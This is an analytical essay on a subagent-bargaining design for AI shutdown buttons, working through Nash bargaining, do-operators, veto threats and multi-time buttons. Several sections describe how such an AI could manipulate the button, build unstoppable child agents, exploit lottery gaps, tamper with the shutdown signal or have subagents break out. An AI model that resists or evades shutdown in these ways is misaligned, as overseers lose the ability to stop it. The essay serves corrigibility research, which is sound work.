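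The correction also weakens the guarantee of shutdown, since setting cL to 0 is enough under A.H.'s formula but not under Nash's. In the example with zero default values, a plan to ignore the button scores 1 × 0.36 = 0.36, which is less than 0.442 but no longer zero, because the shutdown subagent still gets cM in the nine cases out of ten where nobody presses the button. With other numbers, the subagents would agree to ignore the button. If cH were 0.3, cM were 1 and the interrupted work were worth 0.1, ignoring a press would score 0.9 and obeying it about 0.85.

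A.H. suggests that a different bargaining rule might do better, such as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, under which each party's gain is proportional to the most it could have gained. This looks unlikely to help. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) derive, as a special case of their own theorem, the economist John Harsanyi's earlier result that if two parties have the same beliefs, every efficient policy maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that stay fixed as the machine learns. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and both forms of Nash's are efficient, so whichever the designers choose, the AI will maximise some sum w1 × u1 + w2 × u2. It will then have a reason to manipulate the button whenever that sum is higher in one branch than in the other.

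In the second row of the table, the weights are about 0.41 on u1 and 0.59 on u2. Before any manipulation, the weighted sum is about 0.84 if someone presses the button and 0.65 if nobody does, so the agent has reason to give up some utility to get the button pressed.

Subagents that share ordinary beliefs treat the chance of a press as one more thing to bargain over. Suppose the AI could set that chance to any value at no cost. With zero default values, the subagents would settle on 11 in 12, regardless of what the operators would otherwise have done. The weighted sum would then be worth the same in both branches, but this equality is not reassuring. The AI would have no further reason to manipulate the chance of a press only because it had already moved it to the value the subagents preferred.

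### Restoring the do-operators

Wentworth replied under A.H.'s post that the do-operators are "the main piece missing here" and that they remove the incentive to manipulate. He did not work through the combined version, so the calculation here is a reconstruction.

A.H.'s formula doesn't work with the do-operators as it stands, because the AI needs a single set of probabilities to find the expected value of u1 × u2, and the subagents plan for different worlds. Nash's method avoids this problem because each subagent can calculate its own expected gain before the gains are multiplied. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) sets up bargaining in a similar way for agents with different information, who negotiate over expected utilities that each has calculated from its own beliefs.

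With V1 and V2 as in the previous section, and d1 and d2 for the default's values under the same interventions, the AI maximises

(V1 − d1) × (V2 − d2)

The probability p no longer appears. In the building example, V1 is 1 if the AI works normally and 0.95 if it alarms the operators. V2 is 1 either way, since the shutdown subagent assumes the button is pressed and the AI then shuts down. If idling is worth 0 to both subagents, working normally scores 1 and alarming the operators scores 0.95, so the AI works normally. The value cM, which determined the direction of the manipulation in A.H.'s version, also drops out because neither subagent uses it.

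The do-operators don't repair A.H.'s u2, however. If idling counts as shutting down, d2 is 1, so the shutdown subagent can't gain from any plan and every Nash product is zero. Under ordinary beliefs, it could gain from plans that make a button press more likely, but the do-operator removes that possibility. Nash considers only situations in which both sides could gain, so the designers would need a fuller u2 that ranks some useful work above the default and takes account of the first action.

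The four options in the previous section already meet these conditions. The stoppable child agent scores 90 × 5 = 450, and the same child agent with measures to keep operators away from the button scores 85 × 5 = 425. Doing nothing scores zero, and the shutdown subagent vetoes the unstoppable child agent.

Nash's rule also excludes the gamble that the veto allowed, a 1 in 11 chance of the unstoppable child agent, because the shutdown subagent would gain nothing from it, making the product of the subagents' gains zero. Even a 1 in 100 chance lowers the product from 450 to about 401, so with equal bargaining power the subagents choose the stoppable child agent for certain. Under the generalised form of the rule, they would accept some risk of an unstoppable one only if the continuation subagent had more than 99 per cent of the bargaining power.

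A.H. suspects that Nash bargaining may fail because it lets the whole AI be represented as a utility maximiser. But the version with do-operators can be represented that way too. A.H.'s AI manipulates because it knows that its first action affects what the human operators do.

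## Vetoes, the default action and bargaining power

Even with the button out of the bargain, the subagents must still reach an agreement and keep it. Much depends on what happens if they fail to agree, and on whether a subagent can gain by threatening not to agree.

### The default action

Wentworth and Lorell consider the choice of default action the most important new problem their design creates. The AI may end up taking the default, so the default should be fairly harmless by the designers' standards. Doing nothing is the obvious candidate, but it may also be the favorite option of a subagent that wants the AI to shut down.

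In the building-site example, subagent 2 valued doing nothing at 0, the stoppable child agent at 5 and the unstoppable one at −50. If it valued doing nothing at 6 instead, it would veto both child agents and the AI would do nothing, even though subagent 1 would get 90 from the stoppable one.

The designers could weaken subagent 2's veto by choosing a default it likes less, such as leaving the machinery running. The subagents can agree on lotteries, so subagent 2 will accept any mixture of the two child agents worth at least as much to it as the default. If the default is worth d2 to subagent 2, it will accept at most a (5 − d2)/55 chance of an unstoppable child agent.

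| Value of the default to subagent 2 | Highest chance of an unstoppable child agent that it accepts |
|---|---|
| 6 | It vetoes both child agents |
| 4 | 1.8 per cent |
| 0 | 9.1 per cent |
| −20 | 45 per cent |
| −50 | 100 per cent |

A default worth slightly less than 5 gives the most protection, but if the designers misjudge its value by a unit or two, the AI does no work. A much less attractive default keeps the AI working but rules out almost nothing. The AI would also have to take that default whenever negotiations failed.

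One commenter on the proposal suggested keeping "do nothing" as the default and adding another action, which also does nothing but gives the shutdown subagent one extra unit of reward. This satisfies Wentworth and Lorell's assumption that the default is not the best outcome for either subagent. But the cranes still don't move. If the default is worth 6 to the shutdown subagent, the new action is worth 7 and the stoppable child agent is still worth 5, so the shutdown subagent vetoes the child agent.

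The extra action helps only if the subagents use it to compensate subagent 2. They could toss a fair coin between the stoppable child agent and the bonus. That lottery would be worth 6 on average to subagent 2, and the AI would work half the time. With a bonus of 9 units, it could work nine times in ten. But subagent 1 can also use a large bonus to get subagent 2 to accept a worse outcome. Once the bonus is above 494 units, subagent 1's favourite of the lotteries that subagent 2 would accept is to build the unstoppable child agent about nine times in ten and give the bonus otherwise.

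Giving the bonus for stoppable work would be better, because two units would raise the stoppable child agent from 5 to 7, above the default. However, the designers would need a rule that distinguishes stoppable from unstoppable work, and if they had one, they could have written it into u2 from the start.

Another commenter thought the default action was "almost certainly just as hard" as the problem the design is meant to solve. That seems too pessimistic for the toy model, where u2 only has to score the default a little below stoppable work and far above an unstoppable child agent. In a real system, this ranking would have to hold whenever a subagent might use its veto. For example, a crane can safely do nothing before it picks up a load, but not while the load is hanging over a road.

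### Threatening to veto

Wentworth and Lorell would give the continuation subagent most of the bargaining power, so that people can see what the AI does when it mostly pursues u1 and can still shut it down. A commenter objected that this makes little sense if every subagent has a true veto. The commenter argued that each of n subagents could demand 1/n of the benefits and threaten to veto everything else, no matter how the designers arrange the negotiations.

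Suppose the AI has 100 hours before the programmers decide whether to press the button. The subagents must divide this time between building, which only subagent 1 values, and preparing for an orderly shutdown, which only subagent 2 values. Each hour is worth 1 unit to the subagent that wants it, and the default is worth nothing to either. Under the generalised Nash rule, subagent 1 gets 90 hours if it has 90 per cent of the bargaining power. But subagent 2 could announce that it will veto any plan that gives it fewer than 50. If subagent 1 believes this, it accepts 50 hours because the alternative is none.

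The designers could try to set the balance of power through the bargaining procedure, for example by letting subagent 1 make one final offer. It would offer a single hour, and subagent 2 would accept because one hour is better than none. This works only if subagent 2 cannot commit to refusing.

Repeated offers are less reliable. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2023) analyses negotiations in which a proposer does not know exactly what a veto player wants and cannot commit to future offers. If both are patient, the veto player's private information can largely cancel out the proposer's power, although under some conditions the proposer still does as well as if he could commit. Designers could avoid this problem by letting each subagent see the other's utility function. Binding threats would be harder to rule out, because the design needs binding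 contracts, and whatever enforces the contracts might also enforce threats.

The commenter connected the veto threats with *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019), which describes agents that choose entirely by expected consequences. Such agents will threaten anyone likely to give in, and will themselves give in to credible threats, so they gain by committing first. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers head straight for each other, and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins because the other has to swerve.

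If both drivers throw out their steering wheels at once, they crash. In the same way, if subagent 2 commits itself to 50 hours and subagent 1 to 90 before either learns of the other's demand, no plan can satisfy both and the AI takes the default. They would do better to think longer before committing, but each would risk having to respond to a commitment the other had already made. Kokotajlo is not certain that this is a big problem. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, similarly writes in its 2026 research agenda that commitments could help AIs cooperate but could also lock in incompatible demands.

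Economists have found the same danger in formal models. *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2024) models three or more players who each announce the smallest share they will accept. Each announcement becomes binding only with some probability. If everyone must consent to a deal, there is always an equilibrium in which all players make the most aggressive demands and agreement comes late. The paper also cites earlier work by Vincent Crawford on two parties, which is closer to the shutdown design. Crawford showed that both parties make aggressive, incompatible demands if commitments are unlikely enough to hold.

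The 100 hours can illustrate why. Suppose each subagent's demand has a 40 per cent chance of binding it. A subagent whose demand does not bind takes whatever the other leaves, and if neither demand binds, they share the time equally. If both demand 50 hours, each gets 50. If one demands all 100 instead, it expects 54 hours, because its demand may bind when the other's does not. But if both demand 100, each expects only 42, and the AI takes the default action 16 per cent of the time.

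Miettinen and Vanberg found that the delays disappear if a deal needs the consent of all players but one. This remedy doesn't work with two subagents, because either could then decide alone and nothing would stop subagent 1 from building the unstoppable child agent.

### Ways to limit the threats

The commenter who raised the veto threats also suggested three repairs, with doubts about each. One was to let the subagents' shares of computing power determine their bargaining power. But subagent 2 would not need much computing power to insist on 50 hours. Better predictions might even hurt subagent 1, because it would realise that subagent 2 was not bluffing. With few resources, subagent 2 would also be worse at noticing when a child agent ignores the shutdown command, which the designers rely on it to do.

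A veto that sometimes fails does transfer power to subagent 1, but it makes the AI less safe. In the example with two child agents and a default worth 0, if subagent 2's veto works only half the time, subagent 1 can respond to failed negotiations by proposing the unstoppable child agent anyway, with an even chance of getting it. That prospect is worth −25 to subagent 2, so it would accept a deal with up to a 55 per cent chance of an unstoppable child agent. Even with a veto that works nine times in ten, it would accept up to 18 per cent, twice as much as with a fully reliable veto.

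The designers could instead choose the subagents' prior beliefs about how the other will respond, so that neither expects to gain from a threat. Subagent 2 might then use its veto only in extreme cases, such as to stop the AI from building the wrong successor. Suppose the designers intend subagent 1 to have 90 of the 100 hours and subagent 2 to have 10. Demanding 50 is worthwhile for subagent 2 only if it thinks subagent 1 is more than 20 per cent likely to give in, since 20 per cent of 50 is 10. For a demand of 12, the threshold is about 83 per cent. Because the threshold depends on the demand, the designers would need to set beliefs about every possible demand.

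The commenter expected this to be fiddly and to have side effects. A subagent that is certain how the other will behave may wrongly expect similar programs in the outside world to behave the same way.

Choosing subagent 2's beliefs about how subagent 1 responds is still the most promising repair, because the designers can make those beliefs true. They could build subagent 1 to accept a demand for 50 hours slightly less than one time in five and to treat other excessive demands in the same way. Subagent 2 would then have no reason to make threats.

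Strangers would find this harder because they may disagree about which demands are excessive. Kokotajlo gives an example in which two AIs both commit to punishing bullies but end up at war, because one counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying and the other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The designers of a single AI can give both subagents the same standard. But subagent 1 would no longer purely maximise expected utility, because it would have to refuse a binding demand for 50 hours about four times in five, even though accepting would be its best option once the demand had been made.

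### Keeping the agreement

The handover works only if a contract has removed the losing subagent's veto over the second action.

Suppose ten hours remain after the AI sees whether the button is pressed. Subagent 1 gains 1 unit for every hour of building, and subagent 2 gains 1 unit for every hour the machines are safely parked. If the subagents can't agree, the machines stop with their loads in the air, which is worth nothing to either. Under the handover contract, the AI builds for ten hours if the button is unpressed and keeps the machines parked for ten hours if it is pressed. Without a contract, two equally powerful subagents would split the time, so the AI would build for five hours and keep the machines parked for five, whether or not the button is pressed.

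Giving subagent 1, the continuation subagent, most of the bargaining power would make this worse. With 90 per cent, it could keep the AI building for nine of the ten hours after someone pressed the button.

Both subagents want the contract before they learn whether the button has been pressed, but afterwards the one it disadvantages would like to break it. The AI's software therefore has to enforce the contract, for instance by ignoring subagent 1's vote once the button is pressed. While the button's state is still unknown, both subagents have good reason to make this rule hard to break, because each expects the rule to protect it from the other.

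The designers could also write the handover into the software and let the subagents negotiate only over the first action. They would give up little flexibility, because strong reasoners should agree to the handover anyway.

If the subagents expected to bargain over the second action, they would use the first action to prepare. Subagent 1 might favour a plan that leaves heavier loads in the air when the programmers decide. If a breakdown in negotiations then left subagent 2 four units worse off, the ordinary Nash rule would give subagent 1 seven of the ten hours instead of five. Subagent 2 might veto such a plan if it noticed it.

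### Attacks and unequal abilities

One commenter warned that the proposal would give the subagents an incentive to murder each other before anyone pressed the button, to remove the veto, but acknowledged that Wentworth and Lorell had assumed this problem away. In the building-site example, subagent 1 gets 90 from the stoppable child agent but could get 100 from the unstoppable one if subagent 2 were gone. The handover contract reduces the incentive to attack because each subagent already expects to control the second action, but they could still fight over the first.

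Wentworth and Lorell list "subagent break out" among the unsolved problems. They do not know how to ensure that a subagent negotiates instead of "hacking out and taking independent action in the world". An escaped continuation subagent would pursue u1 and plan as if nobody would press the button, so it would be roughly the kind of agent the designers built the button to control.

The same commenter doubted that the balance would hold if one subagent became much smarter than the other. A smarter subagent 1 might not need to attack, because it could propose a child agent with a subtle fault in its shutdown command. Subagent 2 would value that child agent at 5 instead of −50 and accept it. Using the same world model for both subagents would help, because subagent 1 would then be unable to foresee a fault that subagent 2 failed to predict.

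The subagents might well be able to attack each other if they are separate programs, each with its own memory and access to the AI's tools. They could not if they are just two scoring rules that the AI applies to the same list of plans, because scoring rules can't act on their own.

Another commenter proposed replacing the subagents with a single agent whose actions must do better than the default under both expected utilities. For example, the AI could choose the plan with the highest V1 among those whose V2 is at least d2. There would then be no subagents to make threats or break off negotiations. The commenter pointed out that the agent might still want to delete u2 or disable the test. However, a plan to do so would first have to pass the test, and the plan should fail if the agent correctly predicts what it would do afterwards.

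This version gives u2 only the minimum that the test requires. With a default worth 0 and lotteries allowed, the agent would take the 1 in 11 chance of building an unstoppable child agent. The designers could reduce that chance to 1 in 55 by requiring a margin of 4 units above the default.

### Limited reasoners

The argument for the handover assumes that the subagents find the best available deal. Commenters on the proposal considered whether the subagents might instead make the kind of deal that caused trouble in *Why Not Subagents?*, trading shutdowns in some cases for shutdowns in others without changing the overall chance of shutdown.

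According to one reply, the subagents will certainly make the bet on the button, since neither expects to lose anything by it, so any other deal has to appeal to them even with that bet in place. This is a reasonable account of where ideal reasoners would end up, but it doesn't establish which deal limited reasoners would think of first. They might find one that leads them to manipulate the button, and follow it until they thought of a better one.

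The commenter who raised this possibility suggested giving the AI a hint, perhaps by asking it in plain English whether it had considered betting everything on the button. Designers who understood how the AI searches for deals could make this the first deal it considers.

Wentworth replied that, in his view, limits on reasoning stop mattering in practice once a mind passes a certain threshold, which even a moderately superhuman AI would have passed. He gave the example of predicting how a gas will behave. An agent that knows the Boltzmann distribution, a standard formula for how energy is spread among the molecules, can do about as well as a computer the size of Jupiter, because the molecules' chaotic motion destroys all other useful information. He called this a background belief that could be right or wrong independently of the proposal.

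The example is about prediction, where further thought eventually stops helping. Searching for contracts may be different, since an agent that keeps looking could still find a better deal. The bet on the button is simple, though, and a strong reasoner would probably find it.

A system that starts out weaker could still do damage before it switches to the handover. The subagents could agree to replace a bad contract with the handover, because neither would be worse off by its own judgment. But if they had already built an unstoppable child agent under the old contract, the new contract would not stop it.

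## A button that can be pressed at any time

In the two-step model, the programmers get one chance to press the button. A real AI might run for months, and they might want to stop it at any moment. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* therefore extends the design to many moments, with one subagent for each time at which someone could first press the button and one more for the case in which nobody ever does:

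- Subagent ∞ maximises E[u1 | do(button_t = unpressed for every t), observations].
- Subagent T, for each possible time T, maximises E[u2 | do(button_t = unpressed for every t < T, button_T = pressed), observations].

Subagent ∞ is the continuation subagent from before. The others all use the shutdown utility u2 and differ only in when they plan for the button to be pressed. Wentworth and Lorell say that their earlier arguments and the shortcomings carry over to this version, but they don't go through the steps.

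### Three chances to press

Suppose the AI on the building site starts work at nine, and the programmers can press the button at ten, eleven or noon. The AI then has four subagents, named after the times they plan for: ten o'clock, eleven o'clock, noon and never.

The eleven o'clock subagent plans as if the button will stay up at ten and go down at eleven. What the AI would do after a press at ten makes no difference to it, and neither does anything the AI would do in the afternoon if nobody had pressed the button. The same reasoning gives the full list:

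| Part of the plan | Subagents it matters to |
|---|---|
| Work from nine to ten | All four |
| Response to a press at ten | Ten o'clock |
| Work from ten to eleven, if the button is still up | Eleven o'clock, noon, never |
| Response to a first press at eleven | Eleven o'clock |
| Work from eleven to noon, if the button is still up | Noon, never |
| Response to a first press at noon | Noon |
| Work after noon, if the button is still up | Never |

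Each response to a press matters to only one subagent, so an efficient agreement lets that subagent choose it. This repeats the handover from the two-step model three times. The contract must also remove a losing subagent's veto each time, or the ten o'clock subagent could hold up the work for the rest of the day.

In the two-step model, the AI pursues u1 alone as soon as it sees an unpressed button. Here it does so only after noon, because several subagents care about what it does during the hours of work. Between ten and eleven, it still has to satisfy the subagents that plan for a later press. The designers want this because the programmers may still need to stop the AI.

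Critch's result about shifting weights shows how the balance changes. Suppose the subagents' agreement gives 70 per cent of the weight to the never subagent and 10 per cent to each of the others:

| What the AI has seen | Ten o'clock | Eleven o'clock | Noon | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 10% | 10% | 70% |
| Unpressed at ten | 0 | 11.1% | 11.1% | 77.8% |
| Unpressed at ten and eleven | 0 | 0 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
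| Never pressed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| First pressed at eleven | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Until the button is pressed, the never subagent's share can only grow, which can make the AI prepare less carefully for shutdown as time passes. Suppose that in any hour the AI can tie down the loose loads on the site, which loses the never subagent 1 unit and gains 4 units for each subagent that plans for a press still to come. Before ten, the weighted gain is 3 × 0.1 × 4 = 1.2 and the weighted loss is 0.7, so the AI ties the loads down. Between ten and eleven, the gain is 0.8, which is still enough. Between eleven and noon, it is 0.4, so the AI leaves the loads loose, even if it has alarmed the programmers so badly that they are almost certain to press the button at noon.

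Some decline makes sense in this example because the chances to press are running out. On a machine meant to run indefinitely they never run out, but the weights on all the press times still can't total more than 30 per cent, so the weights on distant times have to shrink. One commenter on the proposal suggested that a single agent could instead plan as if there were an even chance of a shutdown decision in the next ten years, however long it had been running. The subagents can't copy this pattern because even odds in every coming decade make a press certain eventually. That would leave no weight for the never subagent, which is the only one that values u1.

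### Investments that pay off later

Another commenter asked whether the vetoes would stop the AI from making long-term investments. Suppose that, if nobody shuts the AI down, doing nothing yields 0 at every step, while investing yields −1 at the first step and 10 at every later step. If the AI's goals are roughly right and an early shutdown is unlikely, people would want it to invest. But a subagent that is sure of a shutdown at the second step expects only the −1 from investing, compared with 0 from doing nothing, so it vetoes the investment.

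In the many-subagent version, most subagents would favour the investment. If u2 counted the work done before the press, the subagent planning for a shutdown at the third step would score the investment at −1 + 10 = 9, and the next one would score it at 19. Only the earliest subagent would lose, but its veto alone would block the investment. Slower investments would face more opposition. If the programmers could press the button at any minute, an investment that took 30 days to pay for itself would have about 43,200 subagents against it.

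Wentworth replied that this depends heavily on u2, because the −1 and the 10s are utilities for the continuation subagent, and the same events "may have totally unrelated utilities" for a subagent that maximises u2. He is right, so the objection is about how the designers write u2. The AI will invest only if every subagent T ranks investing and then stopping at T at least as high as doing nothing and then stopping at T.

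The simplest u2 with this property ignores progress and scores only how the shutdown goes. If an interrupted investment leaves the site as safe as idling would, investing and idling tie, and no subagent has a reason to veto. But if every kind of work tied with idling, the shutdown subagents would have nothing to gain from a deal. A.H.'s u2 had the same problem under the do-operators.

The subagents could also change the investment. The commenter's example has only two options, but an action in this model can combine many smaller ones. Suppose u2 does count the lost unit of work, but also gives 2 units for fences and emergency brakes. If the AI installs these as part of its first step, the earliest subagent scores the combined action at +1 and accepts it. The never subagent should be willing to include the equipment because it expects 10 units at every later step. The equipment has to be ready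 before the first possible press, though, because the earliest subagent gets no benefit from anything installed later.

Designers could instead make the default less attractive. Scoring "do nothing" 1 unit lower would allow this investment, but it would also weaken the veto on unstoppable child agents. An investment with a larger loss at its first step would require lowering the default further, which would weaken the veto more. A u2 that ignores unfinished work but penalizes anything that keeps running after a press would avoid this trade-off, but designers would need to distinguish the two, which is hard when the unfinished work is itself a machine.

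The objection applies more naturally to Thornley's proposal about incomplete preferences, in which the agent still ranks outcomes with the same button state by how well it does in them. A comment in a separate discussion also described that proposal as a set of subagents, with each subagent caring only about worlds where the button is pressed at that subagent's time. When a reader asked how Thornley's proposal relates to the 2024 design, one of the design's authors said that Thornley's work had prompted the idea of using subagents, but that he did not understand its properties well enough to answer.

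### A child agent that checks the button once

Another comment described how the AI could satisfy both subagents and still produce a machine that ignores the button. The AI builds a child agent that checks the button in the first round and then pursues the winner's utility forever. Neither subagent objects, because each is sure that it will win. The programmers are unlikely to press the button in the first round, when the AI has hardly done anything, so the child agent will probably pursue u1 from then on. u1 doesn't depend on the button, and the commenter expected the child agent to eventually destroy the button.

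The reply was that the two-subagent model contains only one opportunity to press the button, and the agent only has to respond to that one. This is a fair defence of the toy model, but it leaves open whether the many-subagent version does better. We can test that using the building site example with three chances to press the button. In the table below, the AI chooses a child agent at nine, doing nothing is worth 0 to everyone, and each check of the button lowers the never subagent's payoff by a few units.

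| When the child agent obeys the button | Ten o'clock | Eleven o'clock | Noon | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At ten, eleven and noon | 5 | 5 | 5 | 90 |
| At ten and eleven | 5 | 5 | −50 | 94 |
| Only at ten | 5 | −50 | −50 | 97 |
| Never | −50 | −50 | −50 | 100 |

If there were only the ten o'clock and never subagents, both would accept the child agent that checks once. It is worth 5 to the ten o'clock subagent and 97 to the never subagent, which prefers it to the child agent that obeys all day. With all four subagents, the eleven o'clock and noon subagents veto it, and only the child agent that obeys all day is acceptable to everyone. If the AI waits until half past ten to build the child agent, the ten o'clock subagent has dropped out, but the eleven o'clock and noon subagents can still veto the one that checks once.

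The extension therefore closes the loophole for every time that has a subagent. If the programmers also expect to be able to press the button at one o'clock, but nobody has added a subagent for that time, the AI can build a child agent that obeys until noon and ignores the button afterwards. The list of times must also cover the child agents' working lives, which may be much longer than the AI's own.

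The extension doesn't close the gap that lotteries leave in the veto, and it gives the AI no more reason to maintain the button. A shutdown subagent objects to a child agent that would ignore a press, but not to one that lets the wiring rust until the button stops working.

### From one button to any instruction

Wentworth and Lorell hope the same approach will work for more than shutdown. People would steer the AI through some interface, and the AI would contain one subagent for every possible sequence of instructions. Each subagent would have its own utility function and would plan as if its own sequence were certain to arrive. By the same reasoning, the AI should follow the instructions and have no reason to influence which ones people give.

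The shutdown formulas fix the button's state only up to the first press, because an AI that has shut down has nothing left to plan. With ten chances to press, that takes 11 subagents. If the button instead let people pause and restart the AI, the whole pattern of presses would matter, and ten chances would give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns. If people could choose among three instructions each time, there would be 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences. The designers would need a utility function for each sequence, presumably from some general rule, because there would be too many to write by hand.

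Wentworth and Lorell also sketch a reason this structure might be common, drawing on work about embedded agents, which are part of the world they reason about. An agent's parts would work against each other if they did not accept direction from one another, so something like corrigibility may be a normal feature of such agents. They imagine roughly this argument. A human operator plans by considering what would happen under each instruction she could give, which amounts to setting the instruction by intervention. If the machine treated the instruction differently, the combined system would waste resources or let outsiders exploit it, so the machine should set the same variable in the same way. A system that nobody can exploit behaves like a market, so the machine should behave like a market of subagents that each plan for a different instruction.

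This is only an outline, and its last step doesn't fully lead to the design. A market can work without unanimous consent. A trader who dislikes a price can refuse to trade at it, but she can't stop others from trading, whereas every subagent in the design can stop the whole AI.

### How vetoes multiply

One commenter thought that the approach plausibly solves the shutdown problem but would fail as a general way of controlling an AI, because detailed control requires exponentially many subagents with vetoes. Even if each is very unlikely to veto a given action, one of them almost certainly will. If each of n subagents has an independent 1 per cent chance of objecting, the chance that at least one does is

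1 − 0.99ⁿ

Suppose each subagent independently has a 1 per cent chance of objecting to an action, and any objection blocks it. The 11 subagents of a shutdown button with ten chances to be pressed would then block about 10 per cent of actions. The 1,024 subagents of a pause button would block all but about one in 30,000. For them to block only 10 per cent, each subagent's chance of objecting would have to be about 1 in 10,000.

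The problem is worst at the start. Each time the AI sees whether someone has pressed the pause button, it rules out half of the remaining sequences, and their subagents drop out. Seeing that no one has pressed a shutdown button rules out only one sequence.

| Chances already past | Shutdown button, still unpressed: subagents left | Chance of a veto | Pause button: subagents left | Chance of a veto |
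|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 10% | 1,024 | Over 99.99% |
| 2 | 9 | 9% | 256 | 92% |
| 4 | 7 | 7% | 64 | 47% |
| 6 | 5 | 5% | 16 | 15% |
| 8 | 3 | 3% | 4 | 4% |

An AI with a pause button would therefore take its default action in most of the early steps and become useful only once few instructions were left to give.

Another commenter replied that, as the time steps get shorter, the subagents become more alike at the same rate as they become more numerous. Suppose the programmers can press a shutdown button every minute, instead of every hour, for ten hours. There would then be 601 subagents, which would block an action 99.8 per cent of the time if their vetoes were independent. But a subagent that plans for a press at 10:00 and one that plans for 10:01 will object to nearly the same things. If all 60 subagents within each hour always voted together, the chance of a veto would be 10 per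 cent, as before. The commenter thought that, with some work, one could replace the separate subagents with a single procedure that maximises an integral over all the press times.

The same commenter suspected that continuous time might weaken the guarantee against manipulation, unless each subagent believed the button could be pressed only at its own chosen time. The formula for subagent T already nearly meets this condition, because it fixes the button's state at every moment up to T. A procedure that pooled neighbouring times to save computation would have to preserve this condition.

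The critic was willing to accept this answer for continuous time but had in mind requests such as building a fusion power plant, baking a chocolate cake or starting a company that sells pottery. Shorter time steps don't make the subagents for these tasks alike. Two sequences of instructions can differ in a single instruction and still require completely different preparations, so the reply addresses the timing of a press but does little for the wider plan.

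Treating vetoes as independent and random is a crude model of strong reasoners, because they would look for an action that all of them prefer to the default. When many instructions are possible, that action has to be useful whatever people ask for next. Acquiring money, materials or computing power fits that description better than any particular job, and few designers would want an AI to start with that. Designers could remove the individual vetoes and let the subagents bargain by weight alone, which would get the AI working on ordinary tasks again. But in the building-site example, only the veto ruled out the unstoppable child agent.

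## Whether the agent influences the button

Wentworth and Lorell were least confident in their claim that the AI would not try to manipulate the button. Commenters on the proposal tested this claim with cases, most of which depend on exactly what scenario a subagent models when it plans as if the button's state were fixed.

### The paperclip lottery

One commenter rejected the claim. Suppose someone has entered the AI in a lottery that it can't decline to play. If it wins, it gets a huge number of paperclips, which u1 values, and becomes harder to shut down. The commenter argued that both subagents would agree to make sure the button stays unpressed if the AI wins.

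The commenter then gave three equally likely scenarios:

| Scenario | u1 | u2 |
|---|---|---|
| A: the button is pressed | 0 | 0 |
| B: the button is not pressed | 0 | 0 |
| C: the AI gets control of the button | 6 | −6 |

The subagents only have to decide whether the AI presses the button in scenario C. Suppose they evaluate the two plans by conditioning on whether the button is pressed. If the AI would press it in C, subagent 1 infers from an unpressed button that the scenario is B, which is worth 0. Subagent 2 infers from a pressed button that the scenario is A or C, which is worth (0 − 6)/2 = −3.

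If the AI would not press the button, an unpressed button means B or C, which is worth (0 + 6)/2 = 3 to subagent 1. A pressed button means A, which is worth 0 to subagent 2. Both subagents therefore prefer this plan, and the actual chance of a press falls from two thirds to one third.

The plan only moves scenario C from the cases that subagent 2 averages over to those that subagent 1 averages over, and it doesn't give the AI a better chance of winning. Both averages rise because C is the best scenario for u1 and the worst for u2.

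Under the do-operators, each subagent has to average over all three scenarios, because setting the button from outside is no evidence about who won the lottery. In scenario C, subagent 1 plans as if the button stays up whatever the AI does with it, and subagent 2 plans as if it goes down. If winning is worth 6 and −6 regardless of the button, then under either plan

V1 = (0 + 0 + 6)/3 = 2

V2 = (0 + 0 − 6)/3 = −2

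| What the AI does in scenario C | Subagent 1, conditioning | Subagent 2, conditioning | V1 | V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presses the button | 0 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Leaves it unpressed | 3 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

Someone replied, suggesting that the commenter had treated the do-operator as ordinary conditioning. The commenter agreed ("I was assuming a standard conditional for the button"), which settles the lottery case in the design's favour.

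However, the subagents are now exactly indifferent about what the AI does with a button it controls. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) points out a similar problem with utility indifference. If an agent is kept exactly indifferent, its choice of action will often be undefined. Designers could add a rule that the AI leaves the button alone when the subagents are indifferent, but it would apply only to exact ties.

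### Pressing the button when things go badly

Another commenter asked whether the AI might use the button to make bad outcomes seem less likely, like the agent that built an arm to press it when a coin landed tails. That agent conditioned on the button staying unpressed, so building the arm let it ignore tails. Subagent 1 plans under do(unpressed), so it would still assign tails a probability of one half and would consider the arm wasted effort.

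If subagent 2 conditioned on "pressed", it could have an incentive to do the opposite and connect the button to something that presses it in calm weather, when the machines are easier to park. The do-operator removes this incentive too. As the reply to the commenter explained, such schemes need a mechanism that causes a press, and both subagents plan as though no such mechanism existed.

### The path from the button to the machines

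For a shutdown to work, the operators have to notice a problem, decide to stop the AI, reach the button and press it. A signal then has to reach the AI and any child agents, and they have to obey it. The do-operator fixes the state of one point in this chain. The subagents can still care about what happens after that point, but they have no reason to protect the steps leading up to it.

One commenter raised a dilemma. If the subagents are certain about the button but not about the signal that reports its state, they might tamper with the signal. If the designers instead make them certain about the signal, the AI might copy itself without the equipment that carries it, because both subagents would assume that the signal arrives anyway. Pressing the real button would then have no effect on the copies.

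Wentworth replied that the AI would change the signal only to make it more accurate. Each subagent plans as though the button will be in the state it wants, so a wrong reading can only hurt it. He was happy for the AI to copy itself as long as the copy also respected the shutdown signal.

Suppose the stoppable child agent needs a receiver for the button's signal, which costs subagent 1 two units:

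| Child agent | V1 | V2 if the designers fix the button | V2 if they fix the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a receiver | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| Without a receiver | 92 | −50 | 5 |

If the designers hold the button's state fixed, subagent 2 expects the child agent without a receiver to miss the press and keep working, so subagent 2 vetoes that child agent. If they instead hold the signal fixed as the child agent reads it, subagent 2 assumes that the stop command gets through even without a receiver. Both subagents then accept the cheaper child agent without a receiver, as the commenter feared.

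Wentworth's reply therefore works if the intervention is on the button itself, as it is in the proposal. The designers would have to ensure that the AI's model represents the button and its signal separately.

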